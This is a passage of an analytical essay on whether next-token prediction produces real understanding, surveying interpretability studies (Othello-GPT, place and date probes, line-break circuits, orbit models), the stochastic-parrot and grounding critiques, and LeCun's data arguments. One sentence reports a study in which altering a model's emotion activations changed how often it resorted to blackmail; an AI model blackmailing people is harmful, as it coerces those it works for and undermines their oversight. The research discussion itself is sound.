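DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the more demanding option 99% of the time when it was necessary and 12% of the time when it was not. Human raters chose it 96% and 10% of the time, though Li and colleagues had used the raters' answers to select the scenarios, which makes the human scores look better. The figures were 100% and 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore distinguished the two cases about as well as the human raters did, while most models chose the more demanding option too often when it was unnecessary.

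Wu, Xue and colleagues set a harder test in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), hiding impossible premises in 1,145 requests full of distracting numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to go along with it only 54.8% of the time. The requests were deliberately selected to make models fail, so this figure doesn't show how models perform in ordinary use. Many of the models had the relevant common sense and could supply it when asked without the distracting task. Similarly, when *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on tables of invented data, the stronger ones could usually read a single cell correctly when it contradicted a well-known fact, but they made more mistakes when a question required several steps.

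These failures do not refute Sutskever, because a shortcut that fails on unusual text raises the loss there, and a model can still gain by replacing it, though perhaps not by much. But the failures show that a model can predict text well while using sound methods for some cases and shortcuts for others. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 also gives little support to the narrow claim, because reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of it.

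### Knowledge of the world or of its authors

Bill Benzon's blog post *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (New Savanna, 2024) objects that Sutskever confuses the world with what people think about it. People perceive the world, form ideas about it and express those ideas in words, and only the words reach the model. Benzon accepts that a model might approximate the ideas, but says it has no access to the reality they describe. He adds that people's ideas conflict, and that nobody could reconcile the views of flat-earthers with those of astronomers.

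The conflict is not a serious obstacle, because a predictor only has to work out which kind of author wrote the text, not reconcile the two views. Chedid's ideal predictor works out which coin is in use in much the same way.

Benzon's main point is partly right. A model trained only on medieval medical books would have to learn the theory of the four humours to predict the text well, and would gain little from knowing about bacteria. If everyone who writes about a subject makes the same mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it.

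But authors do not always understand what determines their next word. AGI Friday borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors keep notes on a new disease they know nothing about. They record that a bat farmer has a cough, and later that he has a fever. The disease caused the fever, whatever the doctors believed, so the best way to predict it from the earlier notes is to learn how the disease develops. Weather records, football results and laboratory measurements work the same way. Text therefore contains some information about the world its authors never had in mind, although Benzon could still argue that it does not contain enough.

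### From the ideal predictor to a trained network

Solomonoff's theory describes an ideal predictor that weighs every program at once, while gradient descent improves a single network in small steps. If a shortcut already works fairly well, and the first steps towards a better method bring no improvement, training may never reach the better method.

A network trained on the digits of π would probably get stuck in this way. The program that calculates π is short, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon give it most of the weight. But half of a method for calculating π predicts the digits no better than guessing, so gradient descent has no gradual improvements to follow. The network would probably memorise some digits and have a loss of about 2.30 nats per digit on the rest.

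A model that partly understands a story or a disease can usually predict ordinary text about it a little better. This makes it plausible that gradual training can lead to real understanding of many subjects, but does not prove that it will.

Real training differs from the ideal in other ways. In his Simons Institute talk, Sutskever compared training to finding the shortest program that produces the data. *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a forum post about the talk, mentions a difference that came up there. The order of the data doesn't matter in that theory, but it affects what a neural network learns. Chedid distinguishes two ways a network can fall short. Its internal summary of the text may leave out something relevant, or the final stage, which turns the summary into probabilities, may use the summary badly. A low loss limits the two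 errors combined, but a network can have a good summary and still predict poorly from it.

Sutskever never said that existing models had reached the ideal. Even in 2023 he told Patel that general intelligence would probably not take exactly this form. In *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is compatible with his original argument, which is about the direction in which training pushes a model, not how far the model gets. But it would be surprising for current networks to generalise so badly if they had already learned most of the mechanisms behind their training text.

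### Stochastic parrots and the meaning of "understanding"

The best-known opposing view comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper largely about the environmental and social harms of ever larger models. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". In their view, the model has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. They argue that its text seems coherent because readers automatically look for meaning in it, as they would if a person had written it.

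Bender had set out the underlying account of meaning a year earlier with Alexander Koller. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually something outside language. They define understanding as recovering that intention from the words. A model trained only on text has no access to the things the words are about, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however well it predicts. They defend this conclusion with a thought experiment about an octopus.

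Sutskever uses "understanding" to mean that the network has learned a compressed, usable representation of the people, events and situations behind the text. AGI Friday uses a purely behavioural standard, arguing that if a model's answers would prove that a human understood, any remaining distinction is philosophical.

If a model could reliably name the criminal in detective novels that nobody had published or discussed, it would meet the standard in AGI Friday. Sutskever would expect the network to contain some representation of the suspects and clues. Bender and Koller could accept both points and still deny that the model understood the story, because it had never connected the word "knife" with a knife.

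The parrot thesis also includes factual claims, which are easier to test. If "stitching together" means recombining phrases from the training data, it poorly describes systems that can handle phrases nobody has written before. If an author's intentions affect what the author writes next, a predictor would benefit from inferring them, as it would from inferring anything else about the source. Bender and Koller therefore need to show that text alone does not provide enough information to infer those intentions.

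Gary Marcus, by contrast, says in a 2023 paper quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* that language models cannot understand "due to their lack of generative world models". He and Sutskever seem to agree that understanding requires a model of the world. They disagree about whether trained networks have one, which researchers can investigate by looking inside the networks.

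## What text predictors have been found to learn

When a network processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers can save these numbers and look for information in them. They usually use a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict some fact, such as where the pieces are on a board, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that fact.

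The network may still not use the information. The lengths of the shadows in a photograph of a chess game indicate the time of day, but they have no effect on the moves. To test whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers alter its activations to encode something false and check whether its output changes to match.

### A board learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move turns any opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's discs to the player's colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The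 data didn't include the rules, or even the fact that the squares form a grid.

After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Next they altered the activations until the probe classified one chosen square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. Without the edit, the average would have been 2.68.

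The edits worked even better, with 0.06 errors, on 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach. Those positions could not have appeared in training, so the network must have been computing the legal moves from its representation of the board.

Linear probes, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations, had error rates of at least 20%. Li and colleagues therefore needed a more flexible probe, which might have computed part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, not as black or white. Linear probes work with those labels, and simple vector arithmetic is enough to change the network's moves.

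Othello-GPT is good evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce a world model, meaning an internal representation of how things are and how they change. But Othello is a small world with complete rules, and the 20 million random games it was trained on cover that world far more evenly than any collection of text covers the real world.

### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They used base models, so their results bear on the narrow claim. They fed in the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and trained linear probes to recover each place's coordinates and each person's year of death. In the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places they had not been trained on, and 84%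 of the variation in years of death. They explained only 36% for places within New York City, probably because many of those places are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the model might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe could then learn where each country lies. To test this, they left a whole country out of the probe's training. The errors more than doubled but stayed well below the level expected by chance, and the probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong location.

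The flaw may be larger than they thought. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on which words tend to appear near it. No network processes the name. The paper also tested vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, so that two towns with the same name have different vectors. The table gives the share of variation that a linear probe recovered from each.

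| What the probe read | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, averaged over the name | 48% | 55% | 54% |
| Vectors for Wikipedia entries | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% | 90% | 82% |

Guessing the average position for each place's country would score at least 96%, so a high score mostly reflects sorting places into countries. No method did well at ordering places within a country. Llama-2 was still more accurate than the Wikipedia vectors, with half its estimates within 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the vectors.

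Word vectors contain information about geography because people write differently about different places. Barenholtz found that the vectors for places further east tend to be closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for places further west tend to be closer to those for the names of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that, in simple word-vector models, such patterns in word use can arrange the vectors for times of year in a circle and those for places on a curved sheet. It also finds similar shapes in larger models.

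This shows that a probe's success cannot distinguish a map from a rich set of word associations. It doesn't show that language models lack a map, since a text predictor could only build one from patterns in text. In one small intervention, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B three prompts, each the title of a famous song, film or book followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the value of a single neuron that tracks dates. Changing that value changed the decade the model predicted. The model evidently uses some of its information about time, although the test covered only three titles.

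The same problem affects research on larger models. As Barenholtz recounts, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in 2026 that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reveal which emotion a character in a story is feeling, even when the story never names it. Barenholtz used similar stories and found that averaged word vectors picked the right emotion out of 12 between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. But Sofroniew and colleagues also found that altering the activations changed how the model behaved, including how often it resorted to blackmail. Barenholtz accepts that his comparison cannot explain those results.

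### Addition, rhymes and line breaks

Networks also learn procedures. Williamson mentions a transformer that "discovers the Fourier transform" in order to add whole numbers modulo 113. In this kind of arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The trick is to turn each number into an angle, with 113 steps making a full turn. Adding two numbers a and b then means adding the angles x = 2πa/113 and y = 2πb/113, which is possible using only their sines and cosines:

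cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

A total of 113 or more completes a full turn and automatically lands on the right remainder. This method covers all 12,769 possible sums without storing any. It is a clear case of training finding a compact general rule, but the task had one simple rule to find.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found procedures of this sort in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, they asked it to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented the word "rabbit", which it then used as the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". So a system that produces one token at a time can still select a later word in advance and write towards it.

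Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how the same model decides where to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The task is harder than it looks, because the model receives tokens and never sees how many characters they contain. The model does roughly the following:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break to estimate how many characters are on the current line.

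2. It estimates the width of the earlier lines in the same way.

3. It compares the two to estimate how much room is left.

4. It compares the room left with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a line break if the word won't fit.

The model stores character counts from 1 to 150 along a curve that twists through six dimensions, although a linear probe recovered the count almost perfectly. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) finds a curve for the release dates of songs, books and films in Llama-2-7B too. A linear probe's success can therefore misleadingly suggest that a model stores a quantity as a single number along a straight line.

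The curve makes the comparison in step 3 possible. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, compare two quantities by multiplying their representations. If the count and the width were represented as single numbers, their product would keep growing as the line got longer and wouldn't indicate that the end was near. With curves, a head can rotate one so that it lines up with the other at a particular gap, such as when the count is a few characters short of the width. The product is then largest just before the line runs out. Several heads use different gaps, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left.

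Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering the model's internal character count. In one prompt, the current line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing the model's count with the count for a line of a different length changed whether it predicted a line break. Deleting the count information seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

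Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses this study to argue that "next-token predictor" describes how a model was trained, not what goes on inside it. The study supports that point well, since predicting a line break is a very literal case of next-token prediction, and the model does it by measuring and comparing lengths. The study also gives the narrow claim some support. Although Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can learn to break lines from ordinary pretraining text. They also suggest that the mechanism may be so clear because the model does this common task so well. Its methods for harder or rarer tasks could be much messier.

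### An impossible map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a network that appeared to have learned a map but had not. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote out routes between them as lists of compass directions. They trained one network on the shortest routes, another on routes that allowed for varying traffic, and a third on random routes.

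All three did well on the kinds of test that Li and colleagues had used for Othello. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one move at a time is too easy a test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, yet it contains no information about the board. They therefore tested whether a network allows the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination ahead. A network with a proper map would always pass. The networks trained on shortest routes and on traffic scored 10% and 5%, and the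 one trained on random wandering scored 50%.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-wandering network. The map included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors cannot fully explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, they got a map much closer to the real one.

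The weakness affected navigation when the network trained on shortest routes had to take detours. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. But the network trained on random wandering, which had produced the impossible map, still completed 97% of routes correctly when half its turns were replaced, so it navigated better than one would expect from its map.

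The training data seems to matter a lot. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to the Othello networks, and the one trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly. Expert games cover a narrow range of positions, so training on them may do little to teach a network the rest of the game. But the championship collection was also more than 100 times smaller, so the comparison can't show whether the range of positions or the amount of data caused the difference.

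### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force weakens with the square of the distance. The same law explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this more general law.

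They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits. They then trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. Next they trained it to predict the size of the force in about 9,000 simulated solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law is

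F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. According to one of them, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), with no role for distance at all. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa's group divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small mistakes would not build up.

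With 100 past positions to work from, the new network represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less precisely. When they limited it to the last two positions, the force came out almost perfectly instead. The reason is visible in the standard approximation for motion over a short time step Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

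Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse, so the network needs the acceleration, which here is the gravitational force per unit of mass. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, so they have not shown that the network uses the force it represents. Still, their result suggests that transformers can learn something like Newton's force-based method, but that training did not favour it when a long record of positions was available. The ellipse method also gave more accurate long-range predictions.

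Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. They trained networks further to report the whole board. Even when the reported board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those on the real board exactly. When given only 100 examples of a new task, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves. Pretraining still helped with larger amounts of data. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves could tell which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. The network had learned a good deal about the board, but had organised that knowledge around the moves it had to predict.

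They also ran a small test on three leading models of mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to give the size of the force at the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could presumably state the law of gravitation, but the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so they may have failed because they didn't recognise the problem. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

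### From prediction to understanding

Othello-GPT shows that a system trained only to predict sequences can model what produces them. But Sutskever's phrase about the "underlying reality" does not specify how fundamental that model must be. Ellipses and gravity are both part of the reality behind an orbit, and a network that only has to extend the orbit can do very well with the ellipse. The loss does not favor the gravitational explanation, which would also cover tides.

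Ordinary text includes worked problems about satellites, pendulums and falling objects, and a model that has learned only ellipses will predict most of them badly. Learning Newton's law therefore improves prediction much more on a varied collection of text than on 10 million orbits. By the same reasoning, a model's understanding should be most reliable where its training data covers a subject in many different ways, and patchy where one shortcut works in nearly every case.

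It is hard to check how far this holds for the largest models of late 2026. Researchers can compare a network with Othello or a street map because they know every rule and every street, but nobody has a complete description of the world that people write about.

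## Whether text contains enough information about the world

A network can learn only what it can work out from its data. Lists of Othello moves contain enough information to reconstruct the board, but it is less obvious that human writing contains enough to reconstruct the world. Some critics think that no amount of text could be enough, because words get their meaning from things outside language. At least on the surface, LeCun's objection is about quantity. He compares all the text on the internet with what a small child has seen, and concludes that text will never be enough.

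### Symbols defined by other symbols

Philosophers call the connection between symbols and the things they stand for grounding. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how a computer's symbols could have a meaning of their own, not just for the people who read them. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more unknown words, and never to the things the words stand for.

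An earlier thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle raises a similar worry. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for answering Chinese questions in Chinese. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) objects that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person does not. A Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single nerve cell in their brain does.

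This reply doesn't answer the dictionary objection. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains, a system with only a dictionary can look up which strings of symbols go with which others, but it has access only to more symbols. This limit applies to the whole system, not just one part of it.

Harnad's solution was to connect the names of categories to sensory representations, but not every word needs its own connection. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words linked by their definitions, and examines how many words a reader must already know to work out the rest. Someone who has seen horses and donkeys can learn "mule" from a definition, then use "mule" to learn other words. So even if grounding is essential, a limited amount of sensory experience might be enough, with text supplying the rest.

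### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen life on land, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies very accurately. It then starts answering A in B's place, and A doesn't notice. One day A writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help.

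The argument depends on the premise that a system trained only on form (the words without the things they refer to) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". This is true if it means that the octopus has no direct connection to real bears, but that implies nothing about how useful the octopus's advice could be. The premise could also mean that text lacks the information needed to give good advice about bears, which is a factual claim whose truth depends on the text.

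The octopus has read only the conversations of two islanders, who had presumably never discussed fighting bears. If the cable had also carried wildlife manuals, thousands of accounts of bear attacks and a good deal of physics, predicting a well-informed friend's reply would involve predicting good advice. Chatbots can already give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could still deny that such a chatbot understands its advice, but that would place no particular limit on what it can do.

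In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without ever having had any senses. Mathematical thought is the easiest case to imagine, since it does not seem to depend on seeing or touching anything. If pure thinkers are possible, a language model's lack of senses does not prove that it cannot think or understand. A pure thinker might still not know what red looks like or how to catch a ball, and the argument does not establish how much a system could learn about the physical world from text.

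### LeCun's calculation

IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported LeCun's latest version of the calculation on 30 November 2026, eight days after his exchange with Musk. LeCun said that a typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the publicly available text on the internet. Each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes per second.

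Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

Sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

LeCun estimates that a large language model's training text and the data a child takes in through the eyes by the age of four each amount to about 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He added in February that people upload the same amount of data to YouTube in about half an hour, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

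He has made this argument for years, and the numbers have changed a great deal. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* quotes a version about two-year-olds that assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres carrying 10 bytes per second each. He used the same overall rate for a four-year-old in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

| Version | Text | Optic nerve | What the child has seen | Sight ÷ text |
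|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 TB | 20 MB per second | 600 TB by age two | 30 |
| 2024 | 20 TB | 20 MB per second | 1,000 TB by age four | 50 |
| 2026 | 60–90 TB | 2 MB per second | 115 TB by age four | 1 to 2 |

LeCun cut his estimate of the data carried by the optic nerve by a factor of ten, while his figure for text more than tripled. The ratio of visual data to text fell from 50 to little more than 1, but he kept his conclusion, so it cannot depend much on the ratio. If only the number of bytes mattered, a model trained on all that text would have had about as much to learn from as a four-year-old. His argument must also assume that what a child sees contains something important that text lacks.

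### Why bytes are a poor measure

The number of bytes in a recording is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from it. At 2 megabytes per second, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes of data and learns almost nothing. The same amount of plain English text would fill about 12,000 novels. Most of what the eyes receive is nearly identical to what they received a moment earlier, while people write mainly to say things their readers don't already know.

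LeCun replied in 2023 that video is more useful for learning precisely because it is more redundant. He is partly right. A system that learns by prediction needs regularities, and data with no redundancy would look like random noise. A child who watches thousands of objects fall sees the same regularity in many settings, and people seldom write it down. But his argument is about which regularities the data contain. It doesn't justify counting bytes, since the ten-thousandth falling object adds as many bytes as the first, but a child learns much less from it.

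Text is redundant too. If a model has a loss of 2 nats per token, or about 2.9 bits, arithmetic coding with that model can store 30 trillion tokens in about 11 terabytes instead of 90. A comparable figure for sight would depend on how well an ideal predictor could predict what a child will see next, which nobody knows.

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for instance, produces about ten characters per second, and each character of English carries about one bit given its context. They put the flow of data from the senses at around a billion bits per second.

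At 10 bits per second, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. The comparison therefore depends heavily on what one counts. The 10-bit estimate covers what people express in their actions, and learning to recognise a cup from any angle probably takes far more than 72 megabytes of visual data.

People blind from birth are a more direct test, because they reach full human intelligence even though LeCun's sum, which counts only sight, would give them a total of zero. A vast amount of visual data is therefore not necessary for human intelligence. But blind people still have other senses, and a body with which to explore the world and learn what happens when they push or drop something, so their case does not show that text alone would be enough.

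### What text reveals about the visible world

Blind people also learn a good deal about colour from conversation, which suggests that language contains some information about how things look. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues tested this on language models in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They compared how text-only models arrange colour terms with a standard colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The two were significantly alike, more so for warm colours than cool ones. A model can evidently learn something from text alone about which colours resemble each other.

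In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues extended this idea to the world as a whole. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as neural networks grow, those trained on images and those trained on text converge on the same representation of the world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, since images and text are both, in effect, shadows of one world.

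One test of whether language and vision models represent things similarly uses about a thousand images with matching captions. For each image, researchers find the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly. They do the same for the captions in a language model, then measure what share of the neighbours match. About 1% would match by chance. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model, compared with the vision model DINOv2. That is far above chance, though about 85% of the neighbours still differ.

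Other measures make the agreement look more extensive than it is. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then measured the similarity again. Any similarity left after shuffling is due to chance. On some measures, this chance similarity was larger for networks with longer lists of activations. Deeper networks also scored higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

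After Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The models still tended to agree about which things are similar (their neighbours), but not about how similar they are (their distances). Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it comes from agreement about neighbours, which is one of the weakest kinds.

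Even that agreement might be misleading. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that it may partly reflect spurious correlations and not a shared grasp of reality. One way to check is to transfer something from a language model into a vision model and see whether it works there, which is what Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did:

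1. For each word, they found the direction in a language model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word.

2. They did the same in the visual part of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures.

3. Using 1,446 words, they calculated a single rotation that roughly lines up the two sets of directions.

4. They took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photograph of a dog. Neither word was among the 1,446.

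Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant. In another test, Murphy and Brostow placed two photographs of the same kind of object side by side and altered only one half of the picture, using four language models as sources. Qwen3-VL reported the new object in only that half 92% of the time, but never did so when the rotation was based on mismatched words.

Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, which could explain why the transfer worked. So Murphy and Brostow repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had never processed text, only pictures sorted into 1,000 numbered categories. Adding a word's direction still raised the score of the right category, but only 23% as strongly as adding the classifier's own direction. Two thirds of the effect also went to closely related categories. Vision networks trained without categories showed no such alignment with the language models. Since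 people chose the categories and have names for them, some of the agreement may come from how people classify things and not directly from the world.

These experiments still used matching words and categories to calculate the rotation. Balestriero and LeCun describe attempts to do without matches. Researchers line up a set of images and a set of captions using only the internal structure of each set, with no record of which images and captions belong together. They then use the result to label pictures from 100 categories. With language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the right label was among the top five guesses up to 56% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

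This partly answers Harnad's dictionary example. If words relate to each other in much the same way as things do, a system can match many words to things from these patterns alone. It still needs some access to the things, in this case through pictures. But the words already contain much of the structure required, which contradicts the idea that form gives no way to learn about what words refer to.

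Balestriero and LeCun also found that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn this structure. They trained a text model with only 109 million parameters to give similar representations to different captions of the same image. It matched 18.4% of DINOv2's neighbours, more than any language model they tested. On the same collection of text, it needed 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction to reach the same agreement. The comparison favours the small model somewhat, because the training data recorded which captions described the same image. An AI system with access to the images had also written many of the captions, so some of the model's information about the visible world did not come from ordinary human writing.

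### What images, video and robots change

Developers can respond to all these objections by training models on more than text, as the leading ones already do, but this does not defend the narrow claim that text alone is enough. If general intelligence requires something that text lacks, that claim is false even if images or video can supply it. The evidence so far is that text contains a lot of information about how things in the world resemble one another. It is much less clear whether text contains enough to support physical skills. In WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), Eric Xing, who heads the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, compares the problem to swimming, which nobody learns from theory alone.

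The objection is considerably weaker against the broad claim. A system that starts as a text predictor can also learn from pictures, recordings and the results of a robot's movements, and if *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* is right, it may need direct experience for only some of its words. But adding images does not guarantee success. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024), three leading models of the time steered an agent around a simulated 3D arena to collect rewards. The models received a picture at each step and wrote commands such as "turn 45 degrees". Children aged 6 to 10 did better than all three on the same 40 tasks. Those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

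LeCun also objects to the broad claim because he thinks the training method is wrong for anything except language. A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The Decoder quotes him as saying that nothing similar is possible for video, because the list of things that might happen next is practically infinite. If the wind is blowing through a tree, for example, no system can predict the exact position of every leaf, and one that tries will waste most of its resources on details that don't matter.

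His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of a scene instead of its pixels. In the simple version that Balestriero and LeCun analyse, training minimises

loss = ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) + Ω(f)

Here x and x′ are two related observations, such as two frames of a video, and f is the network that turns each into a representation. The term ℓ measures how much the two representations differ. A network could minimise ℓ by giving every scene the same representation, so Ω penalises representations that are too much alike. The network can leave out details such as a tree's leaves while still representing the tree. When researchers use a JEPA as a world model, another network predicts the later representation from the earlier one, often taking an action into account.

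### World models in late 2026

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop this approach. The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion but gave no date for its first world model. By September 2026, AMI's head of world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has not yet released a system that can be compared with the leading language models.

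Most of the world models that other developers have released generate images or video, the approach LeCun recommends abandoning for understanding the real world. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. The model can produce up to a minute of video and reconstruct a real scene from a few photographs. PAN 2, which Xing's institute released in November, takes a scene and a written description of an action and generates a video of what might happen next. It is closer to LeCun's idea because it first predicts a change in an internal representation. But it then turns that prediction into video, which lets researchers check it against real events.

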